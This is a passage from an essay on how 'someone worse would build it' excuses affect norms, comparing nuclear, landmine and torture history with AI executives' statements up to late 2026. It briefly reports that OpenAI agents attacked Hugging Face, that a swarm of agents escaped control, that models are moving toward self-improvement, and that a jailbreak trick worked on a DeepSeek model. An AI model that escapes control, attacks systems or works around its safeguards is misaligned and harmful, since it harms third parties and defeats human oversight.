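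Most of Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the project. Holdren, in *Joseph Rotblat (1908-2005)*, calls him the only scientist who quit on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. Colleagues most often told Rotblat that they stayed because they were curious whether the calculations would prove correct. Some thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that even these scientists, who had some social conscience, were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work.

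These are one man's memories of other people's motives, published forty years later in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), but they fit the order of events. The German threat brought many of these physicists to Los Alamos. When it disappeared, they had a half-finished weapon, a new enemy to use it on and a laboratory full of interesting problems, so they no longer needed the original excuse to continue.

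Rotblat, by contrast, needed a cover story. When he asked to leave, the intelligence chief produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat easily refuted it, but the chief still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland. Only the man who stopped had to explain himself, as we would expect if the group had a norm in favour of building. Secrecy also kept his example from having any effect, since others could not feel reproached by his resignation without knowing the reason for it.

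### The hydrogen bomb

The physicist Edward Teller was already making the next version of the argument in October 1945, when he wrote to his colleague Enrico Fermi that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, they could not prevent it and could only delay it by some years. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and American officials began to ask whether they should build the far larger hydrogen bomb, known as the "Super", before the Soviets did. The Atomic Energy Commission's report in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* describes a bomb that could obliterate a hundred square miles or more.

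The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949) under J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee met on 29 and 30 October, and all eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon. They thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing it within five years, but noted that its power had no natural limit, so using it would mean the slaughter of vast numbers of civilians.

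They disagreed about whether American restraint should depend on the Soviets. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment and wrote that "a super bomb should never be produced". They answered the argument that the Russians might succeed by saying that an American programme would not deter the Russians from trying. They added that if the Russians used a super bomb against the United States, it could retaliate with comparable effect from its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say publicly that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspectors.

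The majority's reply is the best answer to the replacement argument in any of these cases, because it holds even if the rival does build the weapon. The six concluded that the United States would lose little if that happened, but only because it already had another deterrent. The same report recommended a larger supply of fissionable material and more atomic weapons for the battlefield, so the committee was not proposing disarmament. A company or government can't conclude that it would lose little by letting a rival go first if it believes the first superintelligence will give its owner a decisive advantage. The reply is open to it if it thinks, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that a rival's superintelligence would destroy the rival too, but then it has a reason to stop the rival as well as itself.

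President Truman ordered the work to go ahead on 31 January 1950. By one official's later account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, said that this left no choice. The United States tested its first full thermonuclear device in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed with a weaker design in 1953 and a full one in 1955. Soviet physicists had started work on the bomb before Truman's decision, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. So the claim that the other side would build it anyway was probably correct. The physicist Herbert York nonetheless judged, in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, that the committee had been basically right. He thought the United States could have waited without much danger, because it had atomic bombs and could have caught up quickly.

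Four and a half years after asking his government to justify building the weapon, Oppenheimer had to justify his own reluctance to build it. At the 1954 hearing that cost him his security clearance, the government's lawyer read him the committee's sentence about never producing a super bomb. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that Oppenheimer maintained that the committee had made clear its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent, though he admitted that the annex opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort.

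This is the best historical support for the normalizing reading, but the taboo Tannenwald describes against using nuclear weapons grew stronger even as building hydrogen bombs became ordinary. A norm against use can evidently survive the failure of a norm against building. Such a norm could help with AI that is dangerous only when people misuse it, but would do little about a superintelligence that might escape control during training or testing.

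### Landmines and the Korean exception

In 1998, Finnemore and Sikkink inferred an emerging norm against landmines from the American plea to keep using them in Korea. The Clinton administration had made that plea in September 1997, when governments met in Oslo to write a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. It argued that mines were essential to stop a North Korean invasion and asked for an exception for the peninsula, along with other changes. Campaigners wanted a treaty with no exceptions, reservations or loopholes, and they could cite a 1996 open letter in which fifteen retired American commanders told Clinton that a ban would be militarily responsible. The other governments refused the exception, the United States withdrew, and the treaty the others signed that December allows no reservations.

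In 1998 Clinton put a time limit on his excuse, saying that the United States would join the treaty by 2006 if it had found suitable alternatives to the mines by then. The promise was specific, but a condition that one government sets for itself binds the next only if somebody else can enforce it. In 2004 the Bush administration abandoned the goal of joining and decided to keep mines that destroy or deactivate themselves, for use anywhere in the world. The Obama administration returned to the narrow exception in 2014, banning American use of the mines outside Korea. The Trump administration lifted that ban in 2020. The Biden administration restored it in 2022, but in November 2024 agreed to supply mines to Ukraine, which had joined the treaty.

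For most of this time, the United States behaved better than its policy required. More than 160 states joined the treaty, and although the United States never did, it stopped exporting the mines in 1992 and barely used any after the Gulf War of 1991. Finnemore and Sikkink were therefore right that the excuse was a sign of a norm, and for about twenty-five years the norm seems to have restrained even a state that wouldn't sign.

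The norm has since weakened among states that had fully accepted it. In the spring of 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced that they would leave the treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Ukraine, already at war, announced in the summer of 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. All six governments cited Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Their reasoning resembles the replacement argument, since they claim that keeping a rule a worse rival ignores only leaves the careful side exposed, but their own mines would not take the place of Russia's.

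The states that left followed the treaty's withdrawal procedure and promised to keep protecting civilians. They said that the ban did not suit countries on Russia's border, which presents their withdrawal as what Deitelhoff and Zimmermann call a dispute over application. But withdrawing goes further than asking for an exception, and five departures in a few months look like a small cascade in reverse. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that weakening the commitment would make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use mines again. Like Pitt, he worried that others would treat a respected country's conduct as permission.

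These states abandoned the ban when they began to fear for their survival. Many AI executives and officials describe the contest with China in similar terms, and if they believe what they say, even a widely accepted norm might not restrain them.

### Torture after 2001

American officials defended harsh interrogation after September 2001 by pleading necessity and by arguing that it was not torture, rather than by saying that someone else would do it otherwise. The norm against torture was as well established as any. The United States had ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1994, and the convention states that no exceptional circumstances whatsoever, including war, can justify torture. Unlike the ban on force in the Nicaragua case, this rule contained no exception that a government could invoke.

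So the lawyers narrowed the definition instead. In an August 2002 memorandum for the White House counsel, Justice Department lawyers concluded that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain accompanying serious injury, such as organ failure or even death. They added that an interrogator charged with torture might still plead necessity or self-defence. The memorandum was secret, and its readers were officials who wanted to know what they could safely order. It gave them an excuse before the act, as Sykes and Matza would have predicted.

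The department withdrew the memorandum after it leaked in June 2004. It opened the replacement by calling torture abhorrent to American law and values and to international norms, but said in a footnote that its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would have been the same under the new standard. President Bush said in 2005 that the United States did not torture. The government publicly affirmed the rule more firmly than before while standing by its decisions about what the rule allowed. A company that promises never to build uncontrollable superintelligence could do the same by changing what it counts as control.

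In *Norm Regress* (2009), Ryder McKeown argued that this episode exposed a gap in Finnemore and Sikkink's life-cycle model, which does little to explain how norms decline. In McKeown's account, norm revisionists inside a government can challenge even an internalized norm. If their challenge spreads, people start to debate what they had treated as unthinkable, and the cascade runs backwards. He described the result as the slow death of the torture norm.

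Some later evidence fits his account. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who thought that torturing suspected terrorists was often or sometimes justified rose from 43% in 2004 to 53% in 2011. American prosecutors never charged the officials who had authorized the programme. Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election after promising to bring back waterboarding and worse.

But American institutions also pushed back. Congress banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment of detainees in 2005. The Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the Geneva Conventions' minimum protections covered the conflict with al-Qaeda, and President Obama restricted all interrogators to the army's methods in 2009. In 2015 the Senate voted 78 to 21 to put that restriction into law. Other states rejected the American reinterpretation, and on Stimmer's account such rejection strengthens a rule. Averell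 Schmidt and Kathryn Sikkink's *Breaking the Ban?* (2019) found that American policy had not changed human rights trends worldwide but had worsened the conduct of states that helped the CIA, especially those with weak legal protections at home.

McKeown was right that an internalized norm can weaken, but "slow death" overstated what happened to the norm against torture worldwide. The damage was greatest among the people who took part and the public that heard the excuse most often. For AI, those groups would be the companies' employees and the American public, so measuring opinion only among foreign governments or academics could miss the damage.

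### Comparing the outcomes

The atomic bomb takes up two rows of the table, because the German and Soviet versions of the argument turned out differently.

| Case | Was the excuse conditional? | Did it lapse when its premise failed? | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade, 1792–1807 | For some speakers, on other powers also stopping | Its premise failed only in part; Parliament abolished the British trade while some rivals continued | Strengthened |
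| German bomb, 1939–1945 | Yes, on a German bomb | For Rotblat, after months of doubt; most colleagues found new reasons | No shared norm against building formed |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1954 | On Soviet ability to build one | Its premise probably held | Weakened against building; strengthened against nuclear use |
| Landmines in Korea, since 1997 | Yes, on finding alternatives by 2006 | Never tested; the next government dropped the deadline | Strengthened for about 25 years, weakened since 2025 |
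| Torture, after 2001 | On an emergency with no stated end | Congress, the courts and a new president restricted the practice | Weakened among the American public; largely survived abroad |

No group in the five cases gave up its excuse because its own condition for doing so had been met, though Rotblat did as an individual. Where the practice stopped or shrank, someone with power over the people doing it had usually refused the excuse, as Parliament did with the slave traders and Congress and the courts did with the interrogators. The governments at Oslo had no such power over the United States, but by refusing the Korean exception they kept the treaty free of a loophole that others could have used.

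These four cases are enough to refute the claims that a justification always confirms a norm or always wears one down, but they can't show how often either happens or give us the odds for AI. The choice of cases is also biased, because people mostly remember the norms that succeeded. We read Pitt's speech today because Parliament eventually agreed with him. Far fewer people have heard of the 1899 Hague declaration, in which governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several great powers declined to renew it in 1907, and within a decade they were bombing one another's cities from the air. If we could count all such forgotten attempts, the record of emerging norms against useful weapons would probably look much worse than these cases suggest.

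## What the leaders of AI companies have said

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Altman and Musk helped found OpenAI that December. The email became public in 2024, after Musk sued Altman and the company.

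Altman's email to Musk was private, so he had less reason than usual to say something he didn't believe. His justification was also consistent with what he had said in public. Three months earlier, he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But Musk was rich and already worried about Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before, so a plan to get ahead of Google was likely to appeal to him whether or not Altman believed in it.

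It is hard to tell how much Altman was conceding. He presumably thought that stopping AI might be a good idea, since he asked whether it was possible, but he didn't say so. He also didn't say why Google would be worse, or what would make him drop the project.

A later email from the same lawsuit dates from September 2017, when OpenAI's founders were arguing about who would control a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk and Altman that they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would create a dictatorship with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. They also objected to any structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They were applying the worry about "someone worse" to their own side, as people do when they accept a rule. But their rule was about how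 much power one person should hold, and it still allowed them to build AGI.

### The warnings of 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, resigned from Google in the spring of 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Like Enron's Fastow, he called his own justification an excuse. He is a good example of the confirming reading, but he never ran an AI company, and by then he wasn't defending anything he still planned to do.

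At the end of that May, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This is the gravest danger that company heads have jointly admitted, and they didn't mention a rival. They also didn't specify who must do what, so in Jurkovich's terms they were endorsing a principle, which a company could hold while training its next model.

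Two months earlier, an open letter had asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. None of the three signed it. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that slowing down "made little sense back then", because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. That reason has nothing to do with China or any other competitor, so at least in retrospect, he would have opposed a pause in 2023 even if everyone had joined it.

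Musk did sign the letter, and that July he announced his own AI company, xAI. He said then that he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that this wasn't realistic, so xAI would try to build it in a good way. He was saying he would prefer that nobody built it, which is more than Altman had said in 2015.

### Amodei before the call to slow down

Amodei has made the argument more fully than anyone else, and often enough that we can see which parts of it change. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones in January 2025, he wrote that this made export controls on chips "even more existentially important". ChinaTalk quoted that line when interviewing him, and he said that three to five American companies had been able to make frontier or near-frontier models and that one Chinese company had now joined them. In its statement on the Paris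 AI summit that February, Anthropic said that democracies must lead in AI and that authoritarian countries must not use it "to establish global military dominance".

By his count, at least two other American companies would have carried on if Anthropic had closed in 2025, so powerful AI would have been on its way with or without DeepSeek. But it is hard to persuade the public that OpenAI or Google would be a catastrophe. China matters so much to his case because an authoritarian government is a much more convincing "someone worse".

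In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the passage to powerful AI "inevitable". He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read this as affirming Anthropic's commitment to racing.

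Amodei did describe how democracies could slow down a little. By keeping advanced chips from autocracies, they would gain a few years and could spend some of that time building more carefully. On a panel with Hassabis at Davos the same month, he said that without the Chinese the contest would be between the two of them, and that he was confident they could work it out. This is an unusually clear statement of when the excuse would no longer apply. It also implies that competition between American companies is no excuse, since their leaders could settle it among themselves.

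He didn't say that building powerful AI would be wrong if there were no authoritarian rival. He rejected the view that AI will certainly, or even probably, turn on people, and thought the odds were good if people acted decisively. He wanted limited rules for the time being, but saw "a decent chance" that much stronger action would eventually be warranted, if there was stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

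### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, gives the most detailed account of who the worse builder is supposed to be. It names the Chinese Communist Party, arguing that no other authoritarian regime is as able to use frontier AI to entrench its rule. In its good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and democracies write the rules. In its bad scenario, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and authoritarian governments use the best models to automate repression.

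Most of the paper is about China's aims, but Anthropic also offers evidence about how much care Chinese developers take. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when they used a common trick for getting around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. These numbers support the claim that a Chinese builder would take less care to prevent misuse. They provide little evidence about whether an American company could control a superintelligence, which requires a different kind of care that nobody has yet demonstrated.

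The paper also contains evidence for the other side. Anthropic cites a projection, based on the two chip makers' plans, that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic adds that Chinese companies have stayed close partly through talent, smuggled chips and "distillation attacks", in which they query American models through thousands of fake accounts and train their own models on the answers. If so, every improvement in the American models also gives Chinese companies something better to copy. Anthropic also credits these companies with real innovations, so they would keep making progress if the Americans slowed down. But if its rivals depend on copying its models, Anthropic can't easily claim that its own progress does nothing to speed them up.

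Anthropic admits that a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. A secure lead might let American companies slow down, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do so. It says that democracies would use the time to set rules, and that the United States would gain leverage over Beijing. It also objects to the word "race" because it sees no finish line in this contest. A justification based on such a contest has no obvious point at which it stops applying.

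In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree who takes a day to say hello. The Decoder described his plan for an alliance of democracies as Cold War logic, but noted that he also presented the state as a possible instrument of tyranny. Amodei wrote that public concern about AI was justified and not just a public relations problem. An executive who wanted only to make racing look normal would have had little reason to call that concern justified.

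### The two essays on pacing the frontier

In January 2026 Amodei treated any substantial slowdown as untenable, but in September he wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development since roughly the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He had said in January that stronger evidence of danger would justify stronger action, and he called for more when he thought he had seen such evidence. This is some evidence that he meant the conditions he set.

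Amodei still argues that a Chinese lead would be worse. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, he says Chinese projects would run "the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing", and that if they escaped those risks, they could dominate the democracies militarily, for example with drones. So he claims the rival would be worse in both senses, less careful and with worse aims. But "carefully preventing" is a generous description of American companies. He wrote the essay partly because OpenAI had lost control of a swarm of agents, and he says in it that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

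Amodei now used the rival more precisely, to set a limit on how far the democracies could slow down. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he held that American companies could slow only by as much as their lead over China, and that any more would let Chinese projects move ahead. He wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. By November he put the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). On his own figures, slowing by the whole lead would rarely give more than one extra year, the low end of the time he wanted, and would leave American companies with no lead.

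The 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic called for in May almost exactly matches the extra year or two mentioned in September. This suggests a more sympathetic reading of the paper, in which export controls are meant to gain time for safety. But in September Amodei still wanted American companies to keep their lead while they slowed, so they could slow only if China also slowed or fell further behind.

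An agreement with China would remove the limit. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, summarises how likely Amodei thought different kinds of agreement were. He thought that a ban on using AI for biological weapons was feasible, that a global body that tested models before release would be hard to give enforcement power, that a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds its own successors) was just on the edge of possible, and that a full pause was unlikely any time soon. Kumari adds that Amodei would require any agreement either to have strong verification or to be limited enough that cheating would bring no existential military advantage. These are real conditions, some of which other people could check, and a speaker who wanted permanent permission to build would have done better to leave them vague.

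In the November essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. Only the first of these reasons depends on a rival. In his post on the essay, Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone, and presumed that he would not.

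Amodei added a promise, in brackets, that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He made no exception for China, although Chinese companies might well carry on and the replacement argument would then be at its most tempting. If he means it, he accepts that a worse rival does not excuse building something he believes to be unsafe.

Anthropic itself would judge whether it had met the condition that it "came to believe differently". Shannon's leaders, who interpret vague norms in their own favour, would find it easy to avoid meeting that condition. Mowshowitz saw no explanation of how Amodei would find out that he was wrong. On the other hand, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) shows Amodei at the Nasdaq on 19 November, before Anthropic's expected sale of shares. A company about to ask investors for money has an obvious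 reason to tell them that stopping is undesirable, rather than volunteer that it might stop.

Amodei was also more open than before about the downsides of taking part. Anthropic's "race to the top" works better from the front, he wrote, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He thereby concedes that the replacement argument is at least partly wrong to assume that the careful builder's presence doesn't speed up the others. He answers that the good effects are larger. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. If this is accurate, a norm can spread this way, because companies that fall short of it lose recruits. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and the practices that win recruits needn't be the ones that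 reduce the danger.

Amodei denied that the strategy was to rush to finish safe AI before somebody else finished an unsafe version. A few paragraphs later he wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". On his account, it doesn't matter which American company is first, but it is essential that China isn't. The distinction is coherent if American rivals would follow a company's example and China wouldn't. In practice, though, those rivals won't be able to tell whether a company is trying to stay ahead of China or of them.

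The most norm-like sentence in any of these texts is about full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's view that this is "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He is describing a fairly specific act, and he includes every AI company. He doesn't say that the act would be acceptable for a careful company with a reckless competitor. "Ill-advised" is weaker than "wrong", but the sentence is closer to a prohibition than anything he says about superintelligence, which is a broader subject.

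From the beginning of 2025 to the end of 2026, Amodei continued to cite an authoritarian rival and to believe that careful building is possible, but he changed his conclusion about speed. He first treated the rival as a reason to hurry, and later as a limit on how much to slow down.

### Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Wang

In 2015, the rival Altman cited was Google. By July 2024, in an opinion piece for The Washington Post, it was authoritarian governments, and he argued that a democratic vision for AI had to prevail over theirs. Both times, he concluded that people like him should build AI. This resembles Los Alamos, where most of Rotblat's colleagues kept working after the German threat had gone. But Google, which was far ahead of everyone in 2015, had serious competitors by 2024, and Chinese companies had become much stronger. Altman's change of rival would be suspicious only if it had happened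 without any such change in the competition.

In September 2026 Altman said he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development, and that this had been "a primary topic of discussions" inside OpenAI in recent weeks, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported. He named two great risks, according to Kumari: people losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power. OpenAI's founders had argued privately about the second risk in 2017. Altman also said that month that no competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". He was accepting the duty-of-care norm and rejecting the usual excuse for careless building, the replacement argument.

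Altman went further in his November essay with Brockman, in which they put keeping human control ahead of building superintelligence and treated control as a condition that any builder had to meet. This reversed the priorities of his 2015 email, in which he took it as certain that somebody would build AI and asked who should be first.

In September, Musk said only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he didn't commit to any policy, whereas Altman promised to match Anthropic's arrangement with outside evaluators. Musk's endorsement is consistent with what he said in 2023, but he had spent the three years in between building larger models.

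Hassabis also agreed in public, according to Parekh. He had already gone further at Davos in January 2026, when an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought he would. Of these statements, his comes closest to what Mowshowitz wanted from Amodei, although he was answering a question and didn't say how long the pause should last.

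Alexandr Wang appears to have changed his position the most. In January 2025, the day after President Trump's inauguration, he bought a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America must win the AI war". The only danger he mentioned was losing. He was then head of Scale AI, which supplied data to AI companies and had contracts with the American military, so the advertisement also suited his business. By November 2026 he was at Meta and had written the warning about losing control that Ansari reposted.

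The change was less abrupt than those two texts suggest. In March 2025, within two months of calling for victory in a war, Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. They warned that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke other states into sabotage or worse. Either Wang changed his mind quickly or he was saying different things to different audiences. In the second case, the advertisement is much better evidence of what he thought a new president would like to hear than of what he believed.

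### Leaders who deny the danger

If the justification is evidence of a norm against building superintelligence, we would expect people who feel that norm to avoid saying that building it needs no defence, but some prominent people in the industry say almost exactly that.

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a category error, because AI is mathematics and code, not a living thing that wants anything. He wrote that the greatest risk was China achieving global dominance in AI instead of the West. He also attacked the motives of people who warned about AI, some of whom he thought would profit from regulation. Sykes and Matza called this condemning the condemners. In a manifesto that October, he called deaths that AI could have prevented, had nobody slowed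 it down, "a form of murder".

Like Amodei, Andreessen cites China as the rival, but he doesn't admit that the technology might be catastrophic. So "China must not win" is very weak evidence of a norm on its own, because people say it whether or not they think they have anything to excuse. In Amodei's case, the evidence comes from what he says alongside it, such as his admission of danger and his promise to stop. Andreessen also goes beyond denying a norm against building. He proposes a norm against slowing down, and he condemns anyone who breaks it with the word "murder".

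Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking that AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. This is a fair objection to the "someone worse" argument, because people who make it are asking for an exception for themselves. That November, Huang told the Financial Times that China was going to win the AI race, then softened this by saying that America had to win by "racing ahead". According to Parekh, he was the one major dissenter from the calls for pacing in September 2026.

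Huang sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, so a slowdown would cost him money more directly than it would most of the others. Even he didn't claim that builders may be careless. In his remarks about Amodei, he said that anyone who wants AI to be safe should develop it in the open, not in a dark room. He and Amodei disagreed about what the duty of care requires in practice, and that disagreement doesn't call the duty itself into question.

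A third kind of statement treats what others call dangerous as good news. Freedom Bunker reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Early signs fall short of the full self-improvement that Amodei condemns, and Anthropic acknowledges that it does a limited version too. But Kilpatrick seems to have felt no need to justify what he described. If a norm against full self-improvement is forming, people at the leading companies do not yet act as if they must explain moving closer to full self-improvement.

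### The statements side by side

The table lists fifteen statements. The last column gives any condition under which the speaker said he would slow down, stop or accept stronger limits.

| Speaker and date | Audience | Danger admitted | Rival | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2015 | Musk, in private | None in the email | Google | None |
| Hinton, May 2023 | Newspaper readers | Serious harm from AI | "Somebody else" | None; he had already left Google |
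| Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, May 2023 | The public | Human extinction | None | None |
| Andreessen, June 2023 | The public | Denies that AI will kill people | China | None |
| Musk, July 2023 | Twitter users | Superintelligence | Other builders, unnamed | A pause, if one were realistic |
| Wang, January 2025 | President Trump | None | Other countries, by implication | None |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Governments at the Paris summit | "Serious risks" | Authoritarian countries | None |
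| Huang, November 2025 | Business readers | None | China | None |
| Amodei, January 2026 | The public | Loss of control, mass casualties | Other companies, then autocracies | Stronger evidence of imminent danger |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | A television interviewer | None in his answer | All other companies and countries | A pause by all of them |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | American policymakers | Misuse, repression | Chinese Communist Party | None |
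| Amodei, September 2026 | The public and the industry | A swarm taking over the internet | Projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party | Slow down by no more than the American lead |
| Altman, September 2026 | The public | Loss of control, concentrated power | None in his reply to Amodei | None |
| Amodei, November 2026 | The public and Congress | Loss of control, misuse | Authoritarian states | Stop if AI can't be built safely |
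| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | The public | Loss of control, even of well-meaning AI | Less cautious companies | Never trade human control for superintelligence |

The table lists prominent statements by people who talk a great deal, so it can't show how often anyone makes the argument. Still, five of the seven statements from 2026 include a condition, compared with one of the eight earlier statements, and Musk called that condition unrealistic.

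### What the words concede

Hardly anyone says that building superintelligence would be wrong if there were no rivals. Musk and Hassabis come closest, because both said they would favour a pause if everyone could be made to join. But someone can prefer that everyone stops without thinking that building is wrong. In Roussel and colleagues' Trust world, for example, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race purely out of self-interest. A pause is also temporary, whereas the prohibition norm has no end date. Amodei concedes less, since two of his three reasons for building would still apply if he had no competitors.

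The conditional norm has better support. Amodei's promise to stop and Altman and Brockman's commitment both imply that building without adequate safety or control would be wrong whatever rivals did. The heads of two leading companies made these concessions on 30 November 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they will last. Both leave the company itself to decide whether the condition holds.

Nearly all of the leaders accept that they have a duty to be careful. Amodei and Altman both use "reckless" or "recklessness" to express blame, and Huang argues about how to be careful, not whether to be. The main exception is Andreessen, who treats moving slowly as the serious wrong.

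The leaders have also become more specific about when their excuses would no longer apply. Altman's 2015 email did not say when his would lapse, while by September 2026 Amodei had tied the permissible slowdown to the size of the American lead and described what a treaty would need. Anthropic's paper of May 2026 is an exception, since it describes a contest with no finish line. The company wrote it for policymakers whom it wanted to tighten export controls, and saying when the excuse would lapse would have weakened that request.

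There is little evidence of what these leaders say in private. Emails from OpenAI's early years suggest that its founders believed the argument and feared a rival's power as much in private as they later did in public. But lawyers chose which emails to file, and all of them date from before OpenAI had a product to sell. There is no comparable record for Anthropic, Google or Meta. The emails make it unlikely that Altman invented the argument later for the public, though an excuse can make an act easier even when the person giving it believes it.

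## How governments, employees and critics have received the argument

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. The New Yorker reported the episode, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells it, adding that one official later concluded it was just a sales pitch. In September 2017, two of OpenAI's founders wrote to Altman and Musk about a different danger, that Demis Hassabis would create a dictatorship. Altman may have feared both, but he warned the officials about China, the rival that mattered to them.

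A norm against building superintelligence would need people like that official, who judge whether a builder's reason is good enough. But the official was considering a request for money, and much of Washington was easier to persuade.

### How the race with China became policy

Transformer dates the American fear of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon began to invoke this fear. In 2018 the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, about the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of users. He warned that if Congress restricted American work on technologies such as facial recognition, the country would fall behind Chinese competitors.

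In the same year, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argued that talk of a race could do harm even if nobody was racing yet, because it discourages the patient discussion that safety requires and may start a real one.

Officials adopted the idea anyway. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls on chips in October 2022. Some of its officials believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance. By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff came back to China.

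President Trump continued to treat AI as a race with China but reversed much of Biden's policy. He revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then his chief adviser on AI, said the model showed that Trump was right, because the order had held American companies back regardless of whether China would do the same. Biden's officials had wanted to keep advanced chips from China, but Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. The two administrations also disagreed about the technology. Another Trump adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

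The government changed its mind about chips, regulation and how powerful AI would soon be, but not about whether to race. This is better evidence for the normalizing reading than anything in the executives' speeches. It isn't conclusive, since two administrations may share a belief because it is true, and DeepSeek's success gave both some reason to hold this one. But people who believed in the race because they feared a Chinese AGI should have reconsidered whether to race when they stopped expecting AGI soon. Instead they redefined winning as getting the world to use American technology.

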